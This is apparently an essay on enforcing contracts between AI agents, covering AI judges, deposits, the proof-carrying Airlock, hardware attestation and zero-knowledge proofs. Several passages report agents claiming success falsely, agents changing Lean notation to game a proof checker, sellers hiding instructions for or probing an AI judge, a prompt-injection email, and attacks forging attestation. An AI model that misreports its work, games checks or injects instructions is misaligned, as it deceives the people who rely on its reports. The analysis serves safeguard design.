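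If each juror is right 80 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of seven about 97 percent. Kleros also selects jurors at random, which makes it harder than under UMA for someone with a stake in the case to vote on it. But Kleros, like UMA, pays people for agreeing with each other, in the hope that strangers will find the truth easiest to agree on. That is plausible when the question is whether a parcel arrived, but less so for a long technical report, where jurors may all expect one another to skim it and be swayed by its presentation. The small job creates a total gain of only 60, which is too little to pay three people to read carefully.

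### AI judges

An AI judge, a model appointed to decide whether the terms were met, could read the whole report for almost nothing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such judges in controlled markets where AI agents trade with one another. The judge receives the finished work and the contract's constraints, such as which data the agent must not touch. It passes or fails the work, and the contract pays or withholds payment accordingly. For tasks with serious consequences, the agent would also lock up a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Tomašev and colleagues add in a footnote that independent bodies should supply the judges, test them strictly and protect them against manipulation. The paper includes no experiment to show how well the proposal works.

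Others have measured how well models do this kind of job. Kota had three models answer 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, using news articles from the time. Each was right on 81 or 82 percent. Wen and colleagues gave models 259 resolved Polymarket disputes, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's answer in about 90 percent of them, though the token holders who decided those answers may have been wrong. Kota reports that UMA's own experimental AI resolver is right about 90 percent of the time and costs only half a cent per question.

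*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the small job, a test of language models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone. The judges saw records of 931 attempts, mostly as screenshots, and were right on 76 to 91 percent of them, depending on the model and the method. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88 percent before discussing their differences, so some attempts were probably hard for anyone to judge. On the cases that nearly every method got wrong, judges built on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected finished work, while judges built on a Qwen model mostly accepted unfinished work.

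Newer models are often much better judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on questions with objectively correct answers. Accuracy ranged from 64.5 percent to 96.4 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored highest. They also found that a consistent judge can still be unfair, since two of the judges gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured answers based on whether they came first or second. A buyer who knew about this bias would have a strong reason to influence whose evidence the judge read first.

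These figures probably overstate how accurate a judge would be in a contract, where the seller gains by fooling it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that reported success when the database showed they had failed, for instance by confirming a refund that never happened. Such claims made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. Advani asked five AI judges to tell these runs from real successes, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and they read only transcripts, so a judge that could inspect the database would have an easier task.

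Advani's agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a dishonest seller could hide instructions to the judge in the work itself. It could also test drafts on a private copy of the judge until one passed, which is easier the more consistent the judge is. Keeping the choice of model secret would make this harder, but then the parties would be agreeing to a judge they couldn't examine.

### How errors raise the deposit

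Suppose the seller of the small job locks up a deposit D. If the judge passes the delivery, the seller gets the price of 100 and its deposit back, and if the judge fails it, the seller gets nothing. Let p be the probability that honest work passes, and q the probability that the seller passes without doing any. An honest seller gains on average

p(100 + D) − D − 70,

and one that does nothing gains

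q(100 + D) − D.

The seller does the work only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

(p − q)(100 + D) ≥ 70.

Sharma's rule for bonds in PACT is the special case in which honest work always passes. (The q in that rule was the chance of catching a cheat, which is 1 − q here.)

The size of the deposit needed depends on the gap between p and q. If the gap is at least 0.7, the price alone is enough incentive and the seller needs no deposit. If a judge can't tell at all whether the work was done, no deposit is large enough.

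Honest sellers must also be willing to take the job. They sometimes lose their deposit because the judge makes a mistake, and if p is below 0.7 they lose money on average even with no deposit. The table gives the smallest sufficient deposit for several judges and what an honest seller then earns on average. The last two rows use results from Wang and colleagues, who combined the votes of six judging methods running on GPT-5-mini. In those rows, q is calculated from the shares they report.

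| Judge | p | q | Deposit needed | Honest seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard to fool | 0.95 | 0.30 | 8 | +25 |
| Easy to fool | 0.95 | 0.60 | 100 | +20 |
| Six AI methods, three votes to pass | 0.933 | 0.116 | 0 | +23 |
| Six AI methods, five votes to pass | 0.674 | 0.039 | 10 | −6 |

Requiring five votes instead of three cuts false passes by two thirds, but it rejects so much good work that the seller needs a larger deposit, and an honest seller would turn the job down. A buyer that insists on a very strict judge may therefore find no sellers.

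The q in those two rows comes from agents that tried and failed, so a seller that studies the judge could do better. Advani's results suggest how much this might matter. A score of 0.65 would typically limit the gap between p and q to about 0.3, and the deposit would then have to be at least 133.

### Human judges and arbitrators

Human judges make mistakes too, and they may make more than AI models when deciding which state's law applies to a case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law applied to a car accident, which 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges chose it 52 percent of the time. In Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), a sympathetic defendant swayed 31 federal judges but not GPT-4o.

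Posner and Saran hesitate to call the judges' departures mistakes. One of the two legal tests left room for discretion, and judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law to reach a fair result. Firms that want their contract read literally might therefore prefer GPT-5. In both experiments, though, the decision-maker was given the facts. The studies show that a model can apply terms to agreed facts, but finding out whether a seller did the work also requires establishing the facts, which is harder.

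An AI judge can answer in seconds for half a cent, whereas suing over the small job would cost 28 dollars or more and take 590 days. Private arbitrators are usually quicker than courts, but they charge for their time.

The human system is stronger on appeals. A higher court can correct a trial judge, who normally has to give reasons. An arbitrator's award is harder to overturn, and American courts generally do so only on narrow grounds such as corruption or evident bias. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for an appeal because it usually gives the same answer. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 percent of disputes. Asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A majority vote of Kota's three models would then have been right about 91 percent of the time, but it was right only 83 percent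 of the time because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to 76 percent, as some models abandoned correct answers in response to others that sounded confident.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. All three of Kota's models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and they were right on 98 percent of those. Kota recommends paying automatically in such cases and sending the rest to a person. For the small job, that person's fee would have to be low.

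It is harder to say who should answer for a wrong ruling. The law generally protects judges and arbitrators from being sued over their decisions, but people know who they are, and arbitrators who rule badly can lose future work. Kalshi's own staff settle its bets, so an unhappy customer knows whom to blame and which regulator to call. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, and Polymarket can't override them. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

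An AI judge has no assets or career to lose, so any compensation would have to come from its supplier. The supplier could lock up a deposit, as the mediators do in the escrow schemes that Goldfeder and colleagues studied. However, a program can detect that a mediator has failed to rule but not that a ruling was wrong. Someone else would have to decide that, and the program would have to rely on their decision.

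## Requiring a proof before each action an agent takes

An oracle or an AI judge usually examines work after the seller has delivered it. By then an agent may have done something that no ruling can undo, such as sending a customer's passport to a stranger. A contract can instead require a check before each action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can't book a hotel or send a document until it has supplied a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong or missing.

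### Code that arrives with a proof

The idea comes from work on operating systems in the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to let people add their own code to a kernel, the core program of an operating system. Code in the kernel can reach all of a computer's memory. A kernel can protect itself by interpreting the added code line by line and checking every use of memory, but this is slow. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the supplier attach a proof that the code would never touch forbidden memory. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed. Necula (1997) set out more of the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

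In one example, a kernel keeps a table with a label and a data word for each user. A user's code may read both, but it may change the data word only if the label isn't zero. The kernel works backwards through the submitted code to compute what must be true for the code to be safe. If the code tests the label before writing, the supplier has to prove that the word is writable whenever the label isn't zero, which follows directly from the kernel's published rules. If someone removes the test, the statement to be proved becomes that the word is always writable, and the old proof doesn't establish that. The safety check therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether anyone has tampered with it.

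Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. A checker about five pages long verified each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. These filters ran about ten times as fast as ones the kernel had to interpret.

Checking is quick because the proof already contains every step. The checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A prover has to choose among many possible steps, most of which lead nowhere. (Computer scientists widely believe that finding solutions is harder than checking them in general, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP question.)

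It therefore makes sense to have the untrusted supplier of the code find the proof, which is the hard part. The supplier can use any method, including guesswork, because a bad proof only gets its code refused. The party running the code has to trust its own safety rules and the checker, both of which can be small enough to examine closely.

Necula and Lee then applied the idea to mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another, in *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (1998). Much later, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues proposed in *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts* that developers should be able to update a smart contract if they prove the new code still meets the original specification.

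### What the agent has to prove

Nobody can prove in advance everything that a language model will do. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore ask for a separate proof for each tool call, a request to take an action such as making a payment or sending an email. The agent can reason freely and change its plan as it goes.

Their contracts represent a situation as a state, s, which records whatever matters to the agreement, such as how much money the agent has committed and who has received which documents. The constraint, C, is a precise statement of what must always be true. If C(s) is false, someone has broken the contract. The agent may see only part of the state, called its view, v.

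Each tool comes with a model, D, of its possible effects. D(s, s′) means that a call starting in state s might lead to state s′. The model has to cover states that occur while the call is running and changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a hotel cancelling a room.

Before a call can run, the agent has to prove its obligation:

for all s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′).

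The call must keep to the contract whatever happens, from every state that the agent can't rule out, so an agent that can see less has to be more cautious. Suppose an agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and can see only that it has already committed between 800 and 900. It can prove that a booking for 1,100 is safe, because 900 and 1,100 make 2,000. It can't prove that a booking for 1,150 is safe, even if the true figure is 800 and the booking would stay within the budget.

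The agent must also prove that the model lists at least one possible outcome. Otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because no listed outcome would break C.

### How the Airlock runs a contract

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It keeps the agent in a sandbox, where the agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. It also holds anything the parties have entrusted to it, such as money in escrow. Anyone can host an Airlock, because the parties can confirm that it is the program they agreed on by using remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running.

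The Airlock begins with a control step, an operation that the agent can't request. This step starts the contract if the escrow is in place, the constraints are satisfied, and enough time remains before the deadline. Otherwise, the Airlock returns what it holds and the contract never begins.

Once the contract is running, the Airlock publishes a numbered view of the state. The agent replies with a proof and a request that names a tool, an input and the view it relied on. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the call once and records the new state. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can fix the proof or try something else.

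The Airlock determines what the agent must prove, because an agent that supplied its own statement could submit a valid proof of something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents have already cheated a submission system this way. The system used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the agents changed the notation so that a statement no longer meant what it seemed to mean.

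Writing a proof takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so the Airlock keeps running control steps between calls. Each step rereads the state and either waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. In one of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget. Say the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 10 euros an hour, shutting them down takes up to half an hour, and the control steps are an hour apart. A control step that finds a bill above 85 euros has to stop the jobs, because if it left them for the next step to stop, they could run for another hour and a half and add 15 euros to the bill.

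These steps can make a proof out of date before the Airlock finishes checking it. The agent therefore has to say how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and prove that the call would still be safe after any number of steps up to that limit. If more steps pass, the Airlock doesn't run the call.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency built its own agent, and the family can't inspect it. Under the contract, the agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the designated consulate.

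The 300-euro payment to the agency is separate from the travel budget. The Airlock holds it in escrow, along with the passport, and releases the payment once the agent has proved that it has a visa and a booking for every night. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

A formula can't determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree at signing on an AI model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews. The model's ratings count as correct under the contract even when they are wrong, so the system inherits the model's errors.

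The paper describes a session in which the agency's agent has a reason to cheat, because Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The table lists the main requests.

| Agent's request | Airlock's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros | Refuses | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Get a rating for Hotel Belvedere | Records a rating of 5 | Asking for a rating breaks no constraint |
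| Ask again for a better rating | Returns the same 5 | The first rating stands if the evidence is the same |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | Makes the booking | The rating and the total are within the limits |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refuses | The address isn't the consulate's |
| Release the 300 euros before the visa arrives | Refuses | The agent hasn't finished the job |
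| Release the 300 euros after the visa arrives | Pays the agency | The agent has the visa and all three bookings |

A second night at 1,200 euros would fail too, because only 1,100 euros of the budget remain after the Aurora booking.

The Airlock doesn't need to detect bad intentions. The email with the false address is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an agent will read. It fools the agent in this session, but the agent still can't prove that the false address is approved. The agent also can't paste the passport into another message, because the Airlock never shows it the passport's contents.

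The payment in the last row also avoids a weakness of two-party escrow, where a buyer can receive the work and then refuse to confirm it. The family cannot block the payment once the agent has proved that the job is complete. For work such as a long report, though, the proof would have to depend on an AI judge's assessment of quality, and a seller could try to fool that judge.

### What the theorems guarantee

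Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. This is their commitment guarantee, and it relies on four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can actually produce.
- The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and never breaks C afterwards.
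- The Airlock runs as specified.

The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and each operation begins in the state where the previous one ended. A control step preserves C by assumption, and a tool call preserves C because the agent has proved that the call will do so. C therefore remains true after every operation.

Under the completion guarantee, a contract in the paper's standard form ends in at most one of three ways. It may never start because something was missing at the outset. The Airlock may settle it, which happens only if the goal has been reached. Or the Airlock may terminate it after a control step finds a reason to, such as an approaching deadline. This theorem relies on the same four assumptions and the standard rules for settling and terminating a contract. A further result is that if the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then.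 This doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job or that a bank will complete the transfer.

The agent doesn't have to be honest or competent for these assumptions to hold, but it does have to be isolated. If it also had the password to the family's payment account, it could spend money directly while the Airlock's records still showed a total within the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the mathematics. Their paper covers one agent working under one contract, and they leave subcontracts and groups of agents that share resources to a second paper.

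### Whether the records match the world

The proofs so far are about the Airlock's records, so they protect the family only if those records describe the world correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues call this requirement fidelity. It could fail, for example, if the Airlock tracked spending by adding up receipts. A merchant can charge a card before the receipt arrives, so the agent could commit more than 2,000 euros while the recorded total was still below the limit.

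The paper's solution is to record the maximum cost of each payment before asking the payment provider to make it. The charges then can't exceed the recorded total, as long as the provider respects each payment's limit and accepts instructions only from the Airlock. The developers can prove that their own code records payments in the right order, but not that the provider will meet these two conditions, so the parties have to rely on evidence or on the provider's promise.

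Similarly, a signed hotel confirmation shows that the booking service issued it, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else. The constraints also have to express what the parties want, since a contract that doesn't require the flight and hotel dates to match would accept a useless trip.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list such assumptions before signing and record who is responsible for each one. They also propose reusable modules, so that many contracts could use the same proofs about a payment tool, for instance. Someone would still have to check that the tools in one module don't interfere with those in another.

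The Airlock alone does not guarantee privacy. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, even if the Airlock blocks every attempt to send it elsewhere.

It is also unclear how often agents would find the proofs they need. AI models can now write many formal proofs, but no general method can settle every possible obligation, and a proof that takes too long is useless. The paper reports no deployment and no measurements of cost, speed or how often agents finish their tasks. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues say a proper test should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that refused every request would never break a contract.

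### Fixed rules as an alternative

A simpler safeguard is a fixed set of rules about which calls may run. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their system with several that work this way, including CaMeL and FORGE. However, a rule strict enough to exclude every dangerous action may also exclude harmless ones. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep the family's three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it would also block spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the other two, a total of 1,900.

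They prove that any safe rule using the same information allows only calls whose obligation is true. An agent that can find the proofs therefore has at least as much freedom under their system as under any such rule. The Airlock also derives the obligation from the contract and the tool models, so nobody has to write a separate set of rules and show that it is safe.

The travel contract, however, doesn't show much need for proofs. An ordinary program could add up the bookings, look up the hotel's rating and compare the passport's destination with the consulate's address. The proofs in the sample session are one-line scripts that leave this work to Lean's automation. Proofs should be more useful when a program can't calculate on the spot whether an action is safe, but the contracts the paper works through involve only arithmetic and lookups.

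### Preventing a breach and getting the work done

Under the paper's assumptions, its subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break," is true only of commitments not to do something. An agent that has agreed to arrange a trip can still do nothing for 30 days, and the Airlock can't prevent this because there is no request to refuse.

Adding "the agent has booked the trip by day 30" to the constraints wouldn't solve this. The control step has to keep C true whatever the agent does, so that step would have to be able to book the trip itself. The family then wouldn't need the agent. The Airlock can enforce a deadline for closing the contract because it can start returning the money without the agent's help.

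Suppose the buyer of the small job puts 100 in the Airlock and the seller never does the work. The buyer gets its 100 back at the deadline. Expectation damages would be 130, so the buyer is 30 short, which is all the gain it expected from the deal.

The family could end up much worse off even though the Airlock enforces every constraint correctly, because the refund covers only the agency's payment. If the agent books three nights for 1,900 euros and the consulate then refuses the visa, the family gets 300 euros back but may still owe the hotels 1,900. The same could happen if the agent made the bookings and then stopped working.

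A refund also gives the seller less reason to finish the job than damages would. Suppose a seller with no future business at stake gets 100 for doing the work and nothing for walking away. If its cost rises from 70 to 110, it will walk away, even though the work is still worth 130 to the buyer. If it expected to pay damages of 130 after receiving the 100, it would do the work at any cost up to 130.

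The seller could make up the difference by depositing 30 of its own money in the Airlock. If the deadline passed before the work was done, the buyer would receive the deposit as well, for a total of 130, and the seller would have the same incentive as under expectation damages. The method can provide compensation, but only if the parties agree on the amount beforehand and the seller has the money to set aside. The parties would also have to decide which failures count, since a travel agency may not want to lose its deposit because a consulate refused a visa.

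Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance but leave the design of both to later work. Sharma argues in PACT that existing specifications for agents make nobody financially liable for a result that never arrives, so PACT makes liability a required term that both parties sign.

Courts seldom order anyone to do the work either, so the difference for the buyer is mostly money. Suing for the 130 would cost about 28, so a lawsuit is better than a guaranteed refund of 100 only if the buyer is more than 98 percent sure of winning and collecting. After a refund, the buyer could still sue for the remaining 30, but a lawyer would cost more than the suit could recover.

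## Proving which program or model is running

The Airlock protects the family only if the program holding its passport is the Airlock. Any commitment made in code has the same weakness. In the double-deposit escrow, the buyer could deter extortion by using an agent that never confirms work it hasn't received and sending the seller the agent's code. But the code deters the seller only if the seller knows that this program will decide whether to confirm, since the buyer might be running a different one that gives in to pressure.

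A smart contract avoids this problem because every computer in the network runs the published code. A large AI model can't run that way, since thousands of computers would have to repeat every calculation and anyone could read the agent's instructions. The seller therefore needs evidence of what is running on a machine it can't see. Programs that decide how to act by reading each other's code need the same kind of evidence.

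### How hardware certifies a program

In remote attestation, hardware identifies the software it is running. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Suppose the buyer runs its agent in one and the seller wants to check which software the agent is running.

1. When the agent's program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the program would produce a different fingerprint.
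2. The processor derives a signing key from a secret inside the chip. The chip's maker, such as Intel or AMD, issues a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The seller sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the version of the chip's security software.
4. The seller checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the measurement against the one it expects. The random number shows that the report is new, and the version shows whether the chip has the latest fixes.

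The seller can do the last step itself or, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), leave it to a separate verifier. If the agent's source code is public, the seller can build the program and calculate the expected measurement. If the code is secret, the report shows only that the program is the same as before, or is the one an auditor examined.

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors, so attestation has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the graphics processor each supply a signed report, and the hardware encrypts the data passing between them. The measured software also has to check the fingerprint of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, before loading them. According to *πCreds* (2026), this protection slows many language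 models only slightly, because most of the extra time goes on moving data between processors.

### Attacks on secure hardware

The seller no longer has to trust the buyer, but it has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. The maker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it, so it could certify a false report. This gives chip makers some power over everyone who relies on such contracts.

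In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a small device between a server's memory and its socket. They work because current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. On Intel's systems, an attacker can extract the signing key and then sign reports about programs that aren't running. Intel once sold a consumer version of the technology that resisted such attacks, but discontinued it partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

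The makers don't consider this their problem to fix. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigation.

The first devices for attacking servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory, were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device from $159 of parts that runs at full speed and drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. An attacker has to visit the server briefly, once, to install the device, and can then carry out the rest of the attack with software. On Intel's system, the researchers gave their own program the measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed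 attestation.

Other attacks don't require tampering with the memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how researchers at ETH Zurich attacked an AMD server chip using their control of the server's basic software and an attached graphics card. They too made a malicious program's report describe a harmless one. AMD treats this as a flaw to fix, and has issued new firmware and planned a further update for server makers in December 2026. Sellers can protect themselves against such attacks by rejecting reports from machines without the fixes.

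A client can verify a genuine server's attestation report and still end up sending its data to a different machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

These attacks matter more for contracts than for ordinary cloud computing. A large cloud company has little reason to cheat its customers over a job worth 100, but the buyer in the small job may keep the server in its own office. A buyer that runs a thousand agents can spread the $159 over all of them. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check what runs, not who runs it. With current chips, the parties should also check who runs it.

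Several proposals would let a verifier check who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. Sakurai's version also works with AMD and Arm chips. The owner signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation report. A report signed with a key stolen from someone else's machine would carry an identifier the owner had not certified. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It doesn't protect against a dishonest technician inside the data centre or a government that compels the owner to give it access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list both as ways to install their device.

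### Proving a calculation without trusting the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can replace trust in the chip with mathematics. Say a seller has promised to write a report with a particular model whose weights are secret. The developer has published c, a fingerprint of the weights. For an input x and an output y, the seller proves that

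there are weights W such that fingerprint(W) = c and running the model with W on x gives y.

If the weights were public, the buyer could run the model again. The proof gives the buyer the same assurance without the weights and with much less computation.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides the task by layers, a model's successive stages of calculation. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the values passing from each layer to the next and proves separately that each layer correctly computed its output from its input. The buyer checks these proofs and confirms that the weights match the announced model. Since the proofs are separate, many computers can work on them at once.

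Making the proofs is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. A proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used ordinary processors and a text of only 16 tokens (words or parts of words). A proof took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

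*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles a larger model in less time. It is mainly about proving how a model was trained, but that includes proving the model's calculations on a text of 512 tokens. Proving the steps it covers took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 16 seconds for one about a hundred times smaller. Longer texts are a bigger obstacle than larger models. One step compares every token with every other, so it takes about a hundred times as much work for a text ten times as long, and a single part of that step already takes more than half the proving time for mid-sized models. A two-minute wait would be fine for the small job, but an agent able to do it well probably uses a much larger model and reads and writes far more than 512 tokens.

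*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a statistical check that takes less computation. The seller first commits to a fingerprint of every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds. The seller then reveals the values along a few randomly chosen paths through the model, and the buyer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and cheating may go undetected because the buyer sees only a sample.

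A deposit can make up for some of that uncertainty. Suppose a seller could save 20 by secretly using a cheaper model, but would lose the price of 100 and a deposit D if caught. The seller gains nothing on average by cheating if q(100 + D) ≥ 20, where q is the chance of getting caught. If the check catches one substitution in five, no deposit is needed. If it catches one in twenty, the deposit has to be at least 300.

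A buyer can also send test questions and compare the answers with those of the genuine model. This needs no cooperation from the seller, but a seller that recognises the tests can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

### Knowing the model without knowing what it will do

A seller who has verified exactly which model the buyer's agent uses still can't predict everything the agent will do. The seller could read a ten-line escrow program and work out what it does in every case, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Even if the seller has also verified that the agent has instructions never to confirm undelivered work, a message that nobody has tried before might still persuade it to confirm.

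Knowing which model is running is still useful because it lets people draw on other evidence, such as others' experience with the same model and instructions. An auditor can also test a model and sign the results together with its fingerprint, so others can confirm they are dealing with the model the auditor tested.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can add to such an audit. Researchers can identify some internal patterns that tend to accompany particular concepts or deceptive answers, and a monitor can look for them while the agent runs. The monitor could run in the same secure hardware, so the other side would know it was running. But it can miss things or raise false alarms, and current methods can't prove from a large model's weights that it will keep a promise in every situation. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by attesting the Airlock, which blocks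 forbidden actions without examining the model.

The buyer, who owns the agent, can also bypass it, however predictable the agent is. If the buyer has its own copy of the key that confirms delivery, a seller can pressure the buyer to use it. The escrow should therefore accept only a key that the measured program created inside the secure hardware and never reveals. This also prevents the buyer from later replacing the agent with one that is easier to persuade, provided the hardware won't give the key to a different program. The buyer can still switch the machine off, and then nobody can confirm delivery and a seller who has done the work loses 270.

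Proving that an owner has done nothing elsewhere is harder still. The startup Action State offers tools that keep signed records of what agents do. Its founder, Steven Mih, acknowledges in Gillin's *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (2026) that preserving a record doesn't show that the record is accurate or includes every action.

### Showing an invention without giving it away

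Secure hardware could be particularly useful for selling ideas, which ordinary contracts protect poorly. An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can discover that the buyer misused the idea and prove it in court. Patents are hard to enforce for similar reasons.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents, rather than people, inspect an invention before it is sold. People can't forget an invention on request, so the proposal uses agents that a computer can delete along with everything they have read. The inventor and the buyer each put an agent in a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the buyer's agent evaluates it and either offers a price within a fixed budget or leaves. If both agents accept,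 the system releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes the whole session.

An invention might be worth 100 with the buyer's investment but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, a buyer in the model would take whatever the inventor revealed, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the 40. In the secure environment, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and each side is 30 better off.

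Zero-knowledge proofs are less suitable here because the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. An agent that could see the item would have noticed that it was an elephant.

The agents will sometimes misjudge the price. The budget limits how much the buyer can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one example, inventions are worth up to 1 and the inventor receives 60 percent of the value. Without a budget cap, the buyer stops profiting on average when errors reach 0.4, but with a cap it profits on average until they reach 0.6. The model's errors are random, but a dishonest inventor could write a description designed to fool the buyer's agent, as a seller might with an AI judge, and the errors would then all favour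 the inventor.

The hardware also limits how valuable a secret the scheme can protect. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that a breach by any one provider comes to light, and C the penalty each would pay. The providers escape detection with probability (1 − p)^k, and each then gets an equal share of the secret's value, V. Stealing doesn't pay if

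V ≤ kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 20 percent chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $250,000, while three providers can safely hold a secret worth up to about $2.9 million. An inventor whose secret is worth more should reveal only part of it.

The result depends heavily on p, the chance of detection. If p is 2 percent instead of 20, three providers can protect a secret worth no more than about $190,000. Stephenson and colleagues hope that break-ins will be detected because they often leave traces. But De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that an attacker can read a protected program's memory on Intel's system in its default mode and then restore the original data without changing the attestation status.

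## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

If the buyer and the seller can each verify which program the other is running, each can use a program that reads the other's code before it acts. Under some conditions, two such programs will cooperate in a single deal between strangers, even with no deposit, judge or prospect of future business to deter cheating.

### The prisoner's dilemma

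Suppose the buyer of the small job must decide whether to pay 100, and the seller must decide whether to do the work, before either can see the other's choice.

| | Seller works | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +30, seller +30 | Buyer −100, seller +100 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer +130, seller −70 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

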